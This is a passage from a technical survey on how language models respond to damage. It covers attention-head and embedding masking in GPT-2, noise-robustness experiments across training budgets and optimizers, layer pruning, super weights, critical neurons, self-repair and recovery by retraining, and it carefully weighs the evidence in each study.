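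They masked whole attention heads in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. To avoid another search through thousands of combinations, they first fine-tuned each model on the ADReSS training transcripts and ranked its heads by the size of their gradients. They then masked equal numbers of heads from both ends of the ranking, so masking 10 percent meant masking the top 5 percent and the bottom 5 percent. They reasoned that the top heads matter for the content of the picture, while the bottom ones may carry subtler features of language that distinguish patients from healthy speakers.

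In a separate experiment, they masked columns of the embedding matrix. Zeroing a column removes one number from the vector of every token, whereas zeroing a row, as in the 2022 study, deletes one token from the vocabulary. The table shows the amount of masking at which each model best separated the 48 test transcripts.

| Model | Heads in total | Heads masked | Accuracy | Embedding columns masked | Accuracy |
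|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 144 | 9% | 0.83 | 93% | 0.75 |
| Medium | 384 | 24% | 0.83 | 66% | 0.85 |
| Large | 720 | 54% | 0.81 | 87% | 0.79 |
| XL | 1,200 | 90% | 0.81 | 66% | 0.81 |

The share of heads damaged rises steeply with model size, and Li, Sheng and colleagues conclude that larger models need disproportionately more damage to reach the same level of impairment. The classification results are weak evidence for this. Each transcript accounts for 2.1 percentage points of accuracy, so the accuracies of 0.83 and 0.81 differ by one transcript. Li, Sheng and colleagues also chose the best share for each model by its accuracy on the test transcripts, and they report that accuracy fluctuated after its peak. The peak could easily shift with a different set of 48 speakers.

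*Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* (Xiao, Christensen and Goetze, 2025) gives an idea of how noisy this test set is. Xiao and colleagues returned to training both models of the pair, and repeated the training 50 times with different random seeds. Their pairs of GPT-2 models and their pairs of Mistral-7B models, which are more than 50 times as large, both averaged 86 percent on the 48 ADReSS transcripts. The standard deviation across seeds was about 3 points, and the best Mistral pair reached 94 percent. Changing only the formula that combines the two perplexities lowered the GPT-2 average to 80 percent. An earlier study had reported 100 percent for trained GPT-2 pairs on part of DementiaBank, but it averaged several transcripts per person. With one score per transcript, on a matched set of 98, Xiao and colleagues got between 80 and 85 percent.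 According to Peled-Cohen and Reichart, only 29 percent of papers on detecting dementia from language report statistical significance or assess robustness.

The two models were also impaired to different degrees at their best shares. The small model did best with only 12 heads missing, when its perplexity had barely risen. The XL model did best with only 120 heads left, long after its perplexity had begun to rise sharply.

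The embedding results undermine any claim about location. The medium model with two thirds of its embedding columns masked reached an accuracy of 0.85, the highest in the sequel and the same as the nine-layer lesion of 2022. If experimenters can tune damage to either the embedding matrix or the attention layers until the model classifies 41 of 48 people correctly, the accuracy can't show which of the two holds what patients have lost.

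### What the perplexity curves show

Li, Sheng and colleagues also measured perplexity alone, which gives much better evidence than the classifier because it involves no diagnoses and no search for the best lesion. They used Cookie Theft descriptions from a different source, a long-running study of people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957, and kept only speakers who had stayed cognitively healthy.

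In the small model, the logarithm of perplexity rose almost linearly with the share of masked heads (a straight line explained 99 percent of the variation). In the large and XL models, it stayed fairly flat until 40 to 50 percent of the heads were masked, then rose at an increasing rate. For XL, an exponential curve explained 99 percent of the variation, compared with 83 percent for a straight line. Masking embedding columns instead had little effect on performance in any of the four models up to 40 or 50 percent, after which performance collapsed, with no significant differences between sizes.

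Within the GPT-2 family, the larger models could lose a larger share of their heads, in this order, before they became much worse at predicting this kind of text. This finding doesn't depend on the comparison with dementia, and it may have a mundane explanation. With half its heads masked, the XL model still has 600, more than four times as many as the intact small model. It also has four times as many layers and longer vectors, so each head contributes a smaller part of the total.

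Li, Sheng and colleagues go further and suggest that the reserve is localized to the attention mechanism, because model size made no difference to the effect of embedding damage. But they didn't damage the feed-forward layers, which might show the same trend. They also had only one trained network of each size, so they couldn't check how much the curves vary between networks of the same design. They propose comparing models of equal size trained on different amounts and qualities of text, as a stand-in for education. If the better-trained models tolerated more damage, the number of heads could not fully explain the reserve.

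## Testing how much random damage a model tolerates

The four GPT-2 models in the dementia sequel differed in several ways. To find out what makes a model robust, researchers train many small models that differ in one respect and damage them all in the same way. Gaussian noise suits this because the experimenter doesn't have to choose which parameters to damage and can set the amount of noise exactly.

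### Running a noise test

1. Measure each intact model's loss on the same held-out text.
2. Add Gaussian noise scaled to a fixed share of each weight matrix's norm, such as 2 percent.
3. Measure the loss again on the same text and record the rise.
4. Restore the original weights, repeat with new noise, and average the rises.
5. Repeat at several doses.

The scaling in the second step matters because two models can compute the same thing with weights of different sizes. If an experimenter multiplies an attention head's value matrix by 10 and divides its output matrix by 10, the model's predictions don't change. Scaled noise has the same effect on both versions, but noise with the same standard deviation everywhere does not.

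The rise in loss measures how fragile a model is, while the loss after damage shows which model performs better once damaged. A fragile model can still have the lower loss after damage if its loss was low enough beforehand. A third option is to report the dose that raises the loss by a fixed amount, which avoids comparing models at a dose that barely affects one and wrecks the other.

### Why the rise depends on average curvature

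Let $\varepsilon$ hold one independent normal value for each weight, with a standard deviation of 1, and let $\lambda$ set the size of the noise. For small noise, the Taylor expansion used earlier for deletions, with gradient $g$ and curvature matrix $H$, gives

$$L(\theta+\lambda\varepsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \lambda\, g^\top\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\, \varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon$$

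Averaging over draws removes the gradient term, because the noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill. In the last term, the product of the noise on two different weights also averages zero, while the square of the noise on any one weight averages 1. Only each weight's own curvature is left:

$$\text{expected rise} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 \sum_i H_{ii}$$

Jacob Springer and colleagues give this result in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The sum of the curvatures is the average curvature times the number of weights. If three weights have curvatures of 100, 1 and 1, noise with $\lambda = 0.01$ raises the loss by 0.0051 on average, and doubling the noise quadruples the increase to 0.0204. Near a minimum, the gradient is small, so the increase from a single draw of noise is usually closer to the average.

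How many draws an experimenter needs depends on how evenly the curvature is spread across directions. If 200 directions share it equally, results from single draws vary by about 10 percent around the mean, and three draws are plenty. If two directions account for nearly all of it, the results vary by about 100 percent, so the experimenter needs many more draws.

The rule breaks down at larger doses. In three models with 30 million parameters, Springer and colleagues found that it matched the actual loss for small noise, but that the loss rose well above the prediction for large noise. They saw the same pattern when they moved a model's weights toward those of a fine-tuned version (one trained further on a narrower task). Watts and colleagues, however, found that the quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage from fine-tuning on computer code. Measuring the loss at the doses of interest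 is safer than inferring it from the curvature. The rule holds where a plot of the rise in loss against the squared dose forms a straight line.

### Longer training makes models more fragile

Springer and colleagues trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters (not counting embeddings) from scratch on web text. They trained separate copies on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The largest amount is extreme for such small models. It gives the 30-million-parameter model about 4,300 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 in a well-known recipe for compute-efficient training and about 1,900 for Llama-3-8B.

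They then added noise of the same size to each copy. With more training, the intact models' perplexity fell steadily, but the noise raised perplexity by a steadily larger amount, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. Past a certain training budget, the increase in the noise's effect exceeded the improvement from training, so perplexity after damage followed a U-shaped curve. Suppose three successive budgets give intact perplexities of 30, 27 and 25, and the noise adds 2, 4 and 8. The damaged models then have perplexities of 32, 31 and 33, so the model with the largest budget goes from best to worst. With stronger noise, the curve turned upward at a smaller budget.

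The noise in this experiment was proportional to the size of each layer's weights before training. The absolute amount of noise was therefore the same across budgets, but the amount relative to the trained weights changed if the weights grew or shrank during training. Watts and colleagues scaled their noise to the trained weights and also found that the standard models with the largest budgets were the most fragile, so the choice of scaling probably doesn't explain the trend.

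A simple network shows how extra training could have this effect. It multiplies two matrices of size $d \times d$ to reproduce a target matrix, and it learns the target's patterns one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ removes an error of $\sigma^2$. But the network stores each pattern as a product of two sets of weights, so each set multiplies the noise in the other. With noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ on every weight, learning the pattern also adds an expected error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. If $d$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, learning a pattern of strength 5 removes an error of 25 and adds one of 10, which reduces the damaged network's total error. For a pattern of strength 1, the error removed is 1 and the error added is 2, so learning it makes the damaged network worse. Late in training, the network learns only such weak patterns. Nobody has shown that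 language models become fragile for the same reason.

### The link to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also moves the weights away from their pretrained values, though not at random. Springer and colleagues found that the distance moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining, so fixing the learning rate is somewhat like fixing the amount of noise. When they fine-tuned the small models on mathematics, code, question answering and text classification, perplexity on ordinary web text rose more in the models that had been pretrained longer, as it had when noise was added.

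A lower learning rate limits this harm, but the model then learns less of the new task. Even with the best learning rate for each task and model, Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining eventually worsened web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks they highlight. On two of the six, it worsened performance on the new task.

A similar effect appeared in OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters whose developers released copies from different points in training. After fine-tuning on conversations, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse on a test of following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on science questions. It did only about as well as the copy trained on 1.5 trillion, although before fine-tuning the model had kept improving as training went on.

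This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because the copies came from a single run and had different learning rates when they were saved, which can affect fragility. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is consistent with the result, since the larger model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter. It would need about 17 trillion tokens to match the ratio at which the smaller one began to decline.

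### Training for flatness

If fragility comes from curvature, training a model toward flatter regions of the loss should make it less fragile. Watts and colleagues tested this by comparing sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, in models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters trained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. At each training step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights.

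Gaussian noise degraded the models trained with SAM less than those trained with AdamW, and the difference was greatest at the largest token budgets. Rounding the parameters to four bits gave similar results. In the 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding raised the loss by 0.14 after AdamW and 0.08 after SAM. At the largest budgets, the increase with SAM was a third to a half of the increase with AdamW.

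Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) might help only because models trained with it learn more slowly, which would make it a form of early stopping. Watts and colleagues tested this for fine-tuning by comparing models that had equal loss before fine-tuning, and the SAM models still forgot less.

Two changes that take less compute also made models more robust to noise and rounding. One was raising the peak learning rate, even to ten times the value that gave the best undamaged model. The other was shortening the final phase of training, when the learning rate is lowered. Both can worsen the undamaged model, so developers who choose training settings by the undamaged model's loss will tend to pick a more fragile model.

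SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but using it only in the final tenth gave much of the benefit for about 10 percent more computation. Watts and colleagues tried using SAM late in training on OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM. Across ten tests, they report that four-bit rounding did 40 percent less damage with SAM than with AdamW. In their scores, most of that reduction comes from one test, the math word problems of GSM8K.

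| Last 50 billion tokens | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, rounded | Other nine tests, intact | Other nine tests, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 44.0 | 21.6 | 43.1 | 40.8 |
| SAM | 42.5 | 35.2 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

GSM8K accounts for about four fifths of SAM's lead after rounding. With one training run for each method, it is hard to tell whether SAM protects this kind of reasoning in particular or the AdamW model did badly by chance. SAM also reduced forgetting by 22 to 35 percent after fine-tuning on two math datasets and one of general instructions, but not after fine-tuning on a dataset about music.

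### Muon and AdamW

The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights, also affects fragility. AdamW adjusts each weight's step based on the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each matrix as a whole and makes the step equally strong along all of the matrix's main directions. Muon usually reaches a lower loss than AdamW for the same amount of training.

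Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models with 30 to 600 million parameters trained with Muon or AdamW. They added noise equal to 2 percent of each matrix's norm and averaged the results over three draws of the noise. Muon's loss rose more than AdamW's at every token budget, and the difference grew with the budget. At small budgets, the Muon models had the lower loss after damage because their loss had been sufficiently lower before it. At large budgets, the AdamW models had the lower loss after damage, although the Muon models were still better when intact. Measuring only the loss after damage at small budgets would therefore have made Muon seem more robust.

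Fine-tuning produced a similar reversal. On a set of math questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter (9.6 billion tokens) in the smallest models and at 10 tokens per parameter (6 billion tokens) in the largest. The reversal therefore came earlier in the largest models, even in total tokens.

To explain this, Li, Gai and colleagues take the score a model gives the correct token, subtract the average score of all the other tokens, and divide by the standard deviation of those other scores. If the correct token scores 12 and the rest average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5. If the standard deviation is 4, the ratio is 2.5, and a disturbance of the same relative size is more likely to give a wrong token the highest score. Across 72 models, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of noise needed to raise the loss by a fixed amount.

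One can therefore predict noise tolerance from the ratio without damaging the model. But the ratio doesn't fully explain that tolerance, because at small budgets Muon's models had the higher ratio and their loss still rose more under noise.

### Disturbing a model that is still training

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (November 2026) reported a much larger effect from a much smaller change. They copied a 77-million-parameter model at step 2,000 of a 5,000-step training run and changed the copy's weights by one part in 100,000. They then trained the copy and the original for another 200 steps on identical data. The two models ended with nearly equal losses but disagreed about the most likely next token at 35.7 percent of positions and gave different answers to 16.2 percent of benchmark questions.

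This tests the training process, not how well a finished model tolerates damage. The change was 2,000 times smaller than the noise that Li, Gai and colleagues used, and by the square rule its immediate effect would be about four million times smaller, but further training amplified it. The two copies drifted apart about as much when Liu and colleagues changed only the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients, which a finished model no longer uses.

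The timing of the disturbance mattered a great deal. After 1,000 more steps, copies disturbed at step 2,000 disagreed with the original on about 27 percent of top predictions, compared with 1 to 1.5 percent for copies disturbed at step 4,000. Liu and colleagues developed a score to identify when training was sensitive, but the learning rate alone predicted the later divergence better. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the final difference between the two copies' updates, compared with 0.64 for the score. Much of the effect may therefore reflect how far the optimizer was still moving the weights at each step.

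The effect was also much weaker in a larger model that had finished its main training. When Liu and colleagues continued training an OLMo model with 1.5 billion parameters at a low learning rate, similar disturbances changed about 2.3 percent of top predictions. Showing the two copies different data made them diverge more than disturbing the weights did, so the 35.7 percent is best read as a measure of how much early training varies.

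### How equal loss hides changed predictions

The loss depends only on the correct token's probability, while the top prediction depends on which token has the highest probability. Suppose a model gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, and a disturbance swaps them. The top prediction changes, but the loss at that position rises by 0.033 if the first token was correct, falls by 0.033 if the second was, and stays the same if neither was. Over thousands of near-ties, the rises and falls mostly cancel.

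Accuracy can also stay the same when answers change. On 200 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the copy disturbed at step 2,000 changed 28 answers, but its accuracy stayed at 56.0 percent. Each question has two options, so each change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and there must have been 14 of each. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model had little of the knowledge needed for most of these questions to begin with, and the changed answers are poor evidence that it lost any.

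Small differences grow as a model generates text, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. If each token has a 1 percent chance of changing, 53 percent of 64-token texts stay identical. At the sensitive checkpoint, 0.8 percent of the generated texts stayed identical.

A noise test should record both the rise in loss and how often the damaged model's top prediction differs from the intact model's. Counting these changes separately for positions where the intact model was confident and positions where its top predictions were nearly tied also helps. Changes at near-ties may be harmless, while the same number of changes at confident positions would mean that the damage had overturned things the model had learned well.

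### What noise tolerance says about representations

A model that tolerates 2 percent noise doesn't depend on the exact values of its weights, which is useful to know before rounding or fine-tuning it. The studies above show that training choices affect this tolerance. But the test measures an average over directions, so a model can pass it even if a tiny step in a few directions would ruin it. The largest finished model in these noise tests had only 600 million parameters, and it isn't known whether the same trends hold in models hundreds of times larger.

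Noise tolerance doesn't show where a model stores its knowledge, or even whether the knowledge is concentrated or spread out. For example, two tiny models might each have 100 weights, multiply each weight by its own input, and add up the results. The first has one weight of 1 with an input of 1, and all its other weights and inputs are zero. The second has 100 weights of 0.1, each with an input of 0.1. Both produce the correct output of 1, and their weights have the same norm.

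Gaussian noise of any given size causes the same average error in both models, because the second is a rotated version of the first and the noise has no preferred direction. A noise test therefore can't distinguish them, even though zeroing the first model's only nonzero weight reduces its output to 0, while zeroing any one weight in the second reduces its output only to 0.99. The first model resembles the gang network, which has a separate unit for each person, and the second resembles the rose network.

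Adding noise to one matrix at a time shows which matrices are most sensitive. As with any lesion, though, a sensitive matrix may only carry information rather than store it, or may only set the scale of a signal that every later layer uses.

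## Finding which parts can be removed and which cannot

Some models can still answer exam questions after researchers delete nearly half their layers, while others stop producing sensible text after losing a single weight. These results, which come from deleting specific parts of a model instead of adding noise everywhere, seem hard to reconcile.

### Removing attention heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed attention heads from translation models, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They trained gates that could switch off individual encoder heads. In an English-Russian model, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The heads that remained longest had specialized roles, often ones a linguist could recognize.

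*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) describes a harsher test, which keeps only the best head in one layer and removes the rest. The translation model had 18 sets of heads, and for 16 of them, this lowered the BLEU score by less than 2 points. But in the decoder's last layer, keeping only one of the heads that attend to the source sentence lowered the score by 18.9 points. In BERT, reducing any one layer to a single head lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

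These results don't mean that most heads do nothing. The second experiment left all the other layers intact, and they may have made up for the missing heads.

### Removing whole layers

Deleting a layer removes its update from the residual stream, so the next layer gets a slightly different input. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that this should do little harm if the update is small compared with the vector it joins. To find a block of $n$ layers to delete, they compared the last token's vector before and after the block:

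$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{\ell}\cdot x^{\ell+n}}{\lVert x^{\ell}\rVert\,\lVert x^{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

This angular distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. If a vector has length 100 and the block adds a perpendicular update of length 5, the distance is 0.016. Gromov and colleagues deleted the block with the smallest distance and then usually retrained the model briefly on web text, a step they call healing.

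Seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters were tested on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came when 45 to 55 percent of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral-7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. Accuracy followed the same pattern on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a given passage. But on GSM8K's math problems, Llama-2-70B got worse as soon as any layers were missing.

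The most expendable blocks were usually deep in the model but did not include the final layer. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) cites the explanation that, in most current models, a layer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it but adds its update to the unscaled vector. The vector grows from layer to layer, so later updates change it proportionally less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) adds that layers in the second half of a model depend little on one another's computations. Deleting one therefore removes its contribution without disrupting the others much, though nearly all of these layers affect the prediction of the current token.

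Other studies disagree about which layers are expendable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) finds that when layers are deleted one at a time, only the first matters much for perplexity. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) also reports that deleting the first layer raises perplexity above 10,000, but it finds that after the first layer, the harm from deleting a single layer increases with depth, so the shallow layers are more expendable. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds that expendable layers sit close together in some architectures and are spread throughout the model in others.

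Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven or nine layers from three models with 8 billion parameters, roughly a fifth to a quarter of each model. They chose the layers either to keep perplexity low on web text or to preserve performance on common-sense questions. Choosing by perplexity mostly removed neighboring layers in the middle and later parts of the model, while choosing by performance on the questions removed layers scattered across it.

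The two criteria also produced very different models. When Kim and colleagues removed the seven layers of Qwen3-8B that individually mattered least for web text, perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 9.7 to 17.5. When they chose the layers using the common-sense questions instead, it rose to 8,624. That second model still averaged 55 percent on six question sets, compared with 74 percent for the intact model and about 38 percent for guessing. When they chose the seven layers one at a time, recomputing the common-sense criterion after each removal, perplexity was 541 and the BoolQ score was 86.4 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for the intact model.

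Researchers who call a layer redundant should name the task and say whether they retrained the model after removing the layer. Gromov and colleagues tried removing the deepest layers except the last. This did poorly on every test without retraining, which they call "healing", but with healing it did about as well as choosing which block of layers to remove by angular distance.

### The super weight

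Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that zeroing a single weight in Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, ruined the model. It isn't the model's largest weight, and zeroing 7,000 other weights, all among the largest, did very little damage.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 7.1 |
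| 7,000 large weights zeroed | 69.2 | 7.6 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1 | 763.7 |
| Super weight zeroed, its activation restored | 50.1 | 476.2 |

The super weight matters because of a very large activation that it creates:

1. In an early feed-forward layer, the gate and up matrices together produce one unusually large intermediate value.
2. The down matrix multiplies this value by the super weight, which is also large. Suppose the value is 300 and the weight is 2, so their product is 600. If 11,000 ordinary products each have a size of 0.002 and random signs, they typically add up to only about 0.2. The one large product therefore determines that entry of the layer's output.
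3. The output enters the residual stream. The residual connections carry the large entry, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation, through all the remaining layers at almost the same size.
4. Later layers come to rely on it. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that such activations can be 100,000 times larger than others and hardly vary with the input. They act as constant terms and draw attention toward the tokens that carry them.

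Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B shrank the super activation by 75 percent. The model then gave more probability to common function words and punctuation, with about twice as much going to "the", five times as much to a period and ten times as much to a comma. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent. The damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9 percent.

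Finding a super weight takes one prompt and no training data. The experimenter runs the prompt and records the largest input and output of the down matrix in every layer. A layer with a spike in both probably contains a super weight. The position of the output spike gives the weight's row, and the position of the input spike gives its column. In Llama-7B, the super weight found this way is at row 3,968 and column 7,003 of the down matrix in the third layer. The experimenter then zeroes the weight and repeats the search until no large spikes remain.

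Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and the maximum was six. Many of these weights were in the second or third layer. Deleting such a layer also deletes its super weights, which may partly explain why early layers are so hard to remove.

To test whether the super activation explains the damage, Yu and colleagues restored it to its original value while leaving the super weight at zero. They report that this recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The other five tests recovered about 31 percent. With either figure, the super weight must also affect the model through something besides the super activation. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026)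 similarly found that, after low-rank truncation of a Llama-2 matrix, restoring the super weight was necessary but not sufficient to bring back the normal activations.

### The 2026 re-test

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletions in five models whose super weights were already known, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights raised OLMo-1B's perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and lowered its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 60.6 to 27 percent. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, so a model can evidently lose the ability to predict ordinary text and still rank four answers fairly well.

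Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether super weights depend on the prompt. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried.

They then zeroed the two largest weights in the down matrices of five other models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2 percent. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because they chose the weights by size alone and didn't look for activation spikes. It does show that a large weight can be harmless, since one of those zeroed in Qwen2.5-1.5B was larger than OLMo-1B's largest weights.

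In the re-test, Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether weights this important are a good place to teach a model something new. They trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights in the two OLMo models on science questions and froze the rest. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 26 percent, which is chance level. Also training each weight's neighbors in the matrix, up to 36,864 weights in all, didn't help. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in OLMo-1B's down matrices raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 percent, though they ran this comparison only once.

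Subramanian and colleagues argue that changing only these weights breaks their relationship to the rest of the layer. This is plausible because when a weight multiplies a very large input, even a small change to it during training can greatly change the output. More than a third of the updates changed a weight by more than 10 percent.

### Small sets of critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for groups of critical neurons instead of single weights. A neuron here is one entry in the output of a matrix. Setting it to zero for every token has the same effect as zeroing the row of weights that produces it. They added noise to the embeddings of a short text 100 times and ranked all the neurons by how much their values changed. They then zeroed neurons in order from the top of the ranking until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

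In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, disabling between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to cause collapse. Most of these neurons were in down-projection matrices near the beginning or end of the model. Disabling three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000, while disabling 45 in Qwen2.5-32B raised its perplexity to only 101, so "collapse" covers very different amounts of harm. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern in larger components, with a very small number of experts playing a pivotal role in the model.

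Qin and colleagues also tested combinations of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models. The table gives the range of perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Neurons silenced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

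The re-test found that zeroing large weights did no harm in some models, including base versions of these two Llama models. Even if Subramanian and colleagues had happened to zero weights belonging to two of the four critical neurons, they would probably have seen almost no effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B was also unharmed, and Qin and colleagues found 11 critical neurons in it.

### Self-repair and interchangeable parts

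A model can keep working without a part because other parts already do the same job, or because they start doing it once the part is gone, which is called self-repair. Interpretability researchers found an example of self-repair in the smallest GPT-2, using prompts like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Certain heads copy John's name to the output. When the researchers disabled them, other heads that had contributed little, which they called backup heads, began to copy the name instead.

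A later study found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows severed heads. The effect also appeared in a model trained without dropout, so dropout, which randomly disables units during training, can't be the only cause.

Suppose two parts, A and B, can both raise the score of "Apple" as the owner of Beats Music. B adds nothing while A is working, but if A is missing, B adds what A would have added. The other parts together put "Apple" 1 point behind "Google".

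| Removed | A adds | B adds | Lead of "Apple" over "Google" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A | – | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | – | 2 |
| Both | – | – | −1 |

A sweep would record no effect for A or B, just as it would for a part that does nothing. Only removing both reveals that the model needs one of them. Self-repair also hides A's contribution from the log-odds of the answer. If both parts always added 3, the lead would start at 5 and drop to 2 when either was missing. The answer would stay correct, but the smaller lead would show that a part was missing.

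An experimenter can measure self-repair by comparing how much a part adds to the answer's score in the intact model with how far the score falls when the part is removed. In the table, A adds 3 points, but removing it does not lower the score, so the repair is complete. If the score had fallen by 1 point, the repair would have been two thirds complete.

Qin and colleagues suggest that when they silence some critical neurons, the remaining ones partly compensate. The perplexities they report are also consistent with redundancy, in which all four neurons always supply the same signal and any one of them is nearly enough. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the remaining neurons change their output when the others are silenced.

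### Recovery by retraining

A damaged model can also recover through retraining, but some of the recovery may be new learning. In *Healing Powers of BERT*, Han, Zhang and Simion (2024) replaced the weights in some of BERT's layers with random numbers, then fine-tuned the whole model on six text classification tasks. They also repeated the test with every layer randomized, which shows how well fine-tuning works when there is almost nothing left to recover. The table gives the 12-layer version's F1 scores, which both missed cases and false alarms lower, on four of the tasks.

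| Task | Intact | Bottom six layers randomized | Top six layers randomized | All layers randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.1 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 75.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 82.4 | 76.9 | 80.9 | 76.1 |
| News topics | 94.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 90.4 |
| Financial tweets | 89.4 | 84.4 | 88.1 | 76.0 |

A model with every layer randomized scores 90.4 on news topics, so a score of 91.8 does not by itself show an almost complete recovery. Recovery is better measured as a share of the gap between the fully randomized model's score and the intact model's. By that measure, a model kept between 13 and 81 percent of the benefit of pretraining when its bottom half was randomized, depending on the task, and between 75 and 97 percent when its top half was.

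Han and colleagues attribute the greater harm from damaging the lower layers to the basic linguistic features in those layers. The order of the layers may also explain it. Random lower layers pass meaningless vectors to the intact layers above them. If the upper layers are random instead, the layers below them still work normally, and fine-tuning only has to learn how to use their output. The greater harm therefore doesn't show that the lower layers store more knowledge. In a 24-layer BERT, fine-tuning failed completely in three runs with damage to the lower layers, which suggests that the damage can also make the model hard to train.

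Retraining can also restore some abilities and not others. After Gromov and colleagues removed layers and healed the models, the loss rose slowly and steadily with the number of missing layers, even past the point where MMLU accuracy dropped to guessing. A healed model can therefore predict web text nearly as well as before and still do no better than guessing on MMLU. Gromov and colleagues think that healing mainly repairs the join between layers that weren't previously adjacent, and doesn't teach the model new facts. This is likely because they retrained the models on little data, at most 328 million tokens of general web text. An experimenter who retrains longer, or on text similar to the test, would need a control like the fully randomized BERT.

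### Why a critical weight need not hold knowledge

A model can depend on a weight that stores no facts, and the super activation is good evidence of this. Its value is nearly the same for every text, so it can't indicate whether a question is about Beats Music or Iron Man. Yet restoring this one value recovered about a third of the accuracy that Llama-7B had lost. The facts behind that third must still have been in the other weights, but the model couldn't use them without the activation.

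The pattern of failures also suggests a general breakdown. When Qin and colleagues silenced the critical neurons in three models with about 70 billion parameters, all three scored zero on seven tests, including multiple-choice tests on which guessing would have earned some points. The models therefore no longer gave usable replies, so these tests can't measure what they still knew. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes the output of models damaged in this way as repetitive noise.

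## Comparing which abilities fail first

Damage can show which abilities fail first only if it is mild enough to leave some of them intact, since a model that produces only noise has lost them all. The tests must also differ in little besides the ability they measure.

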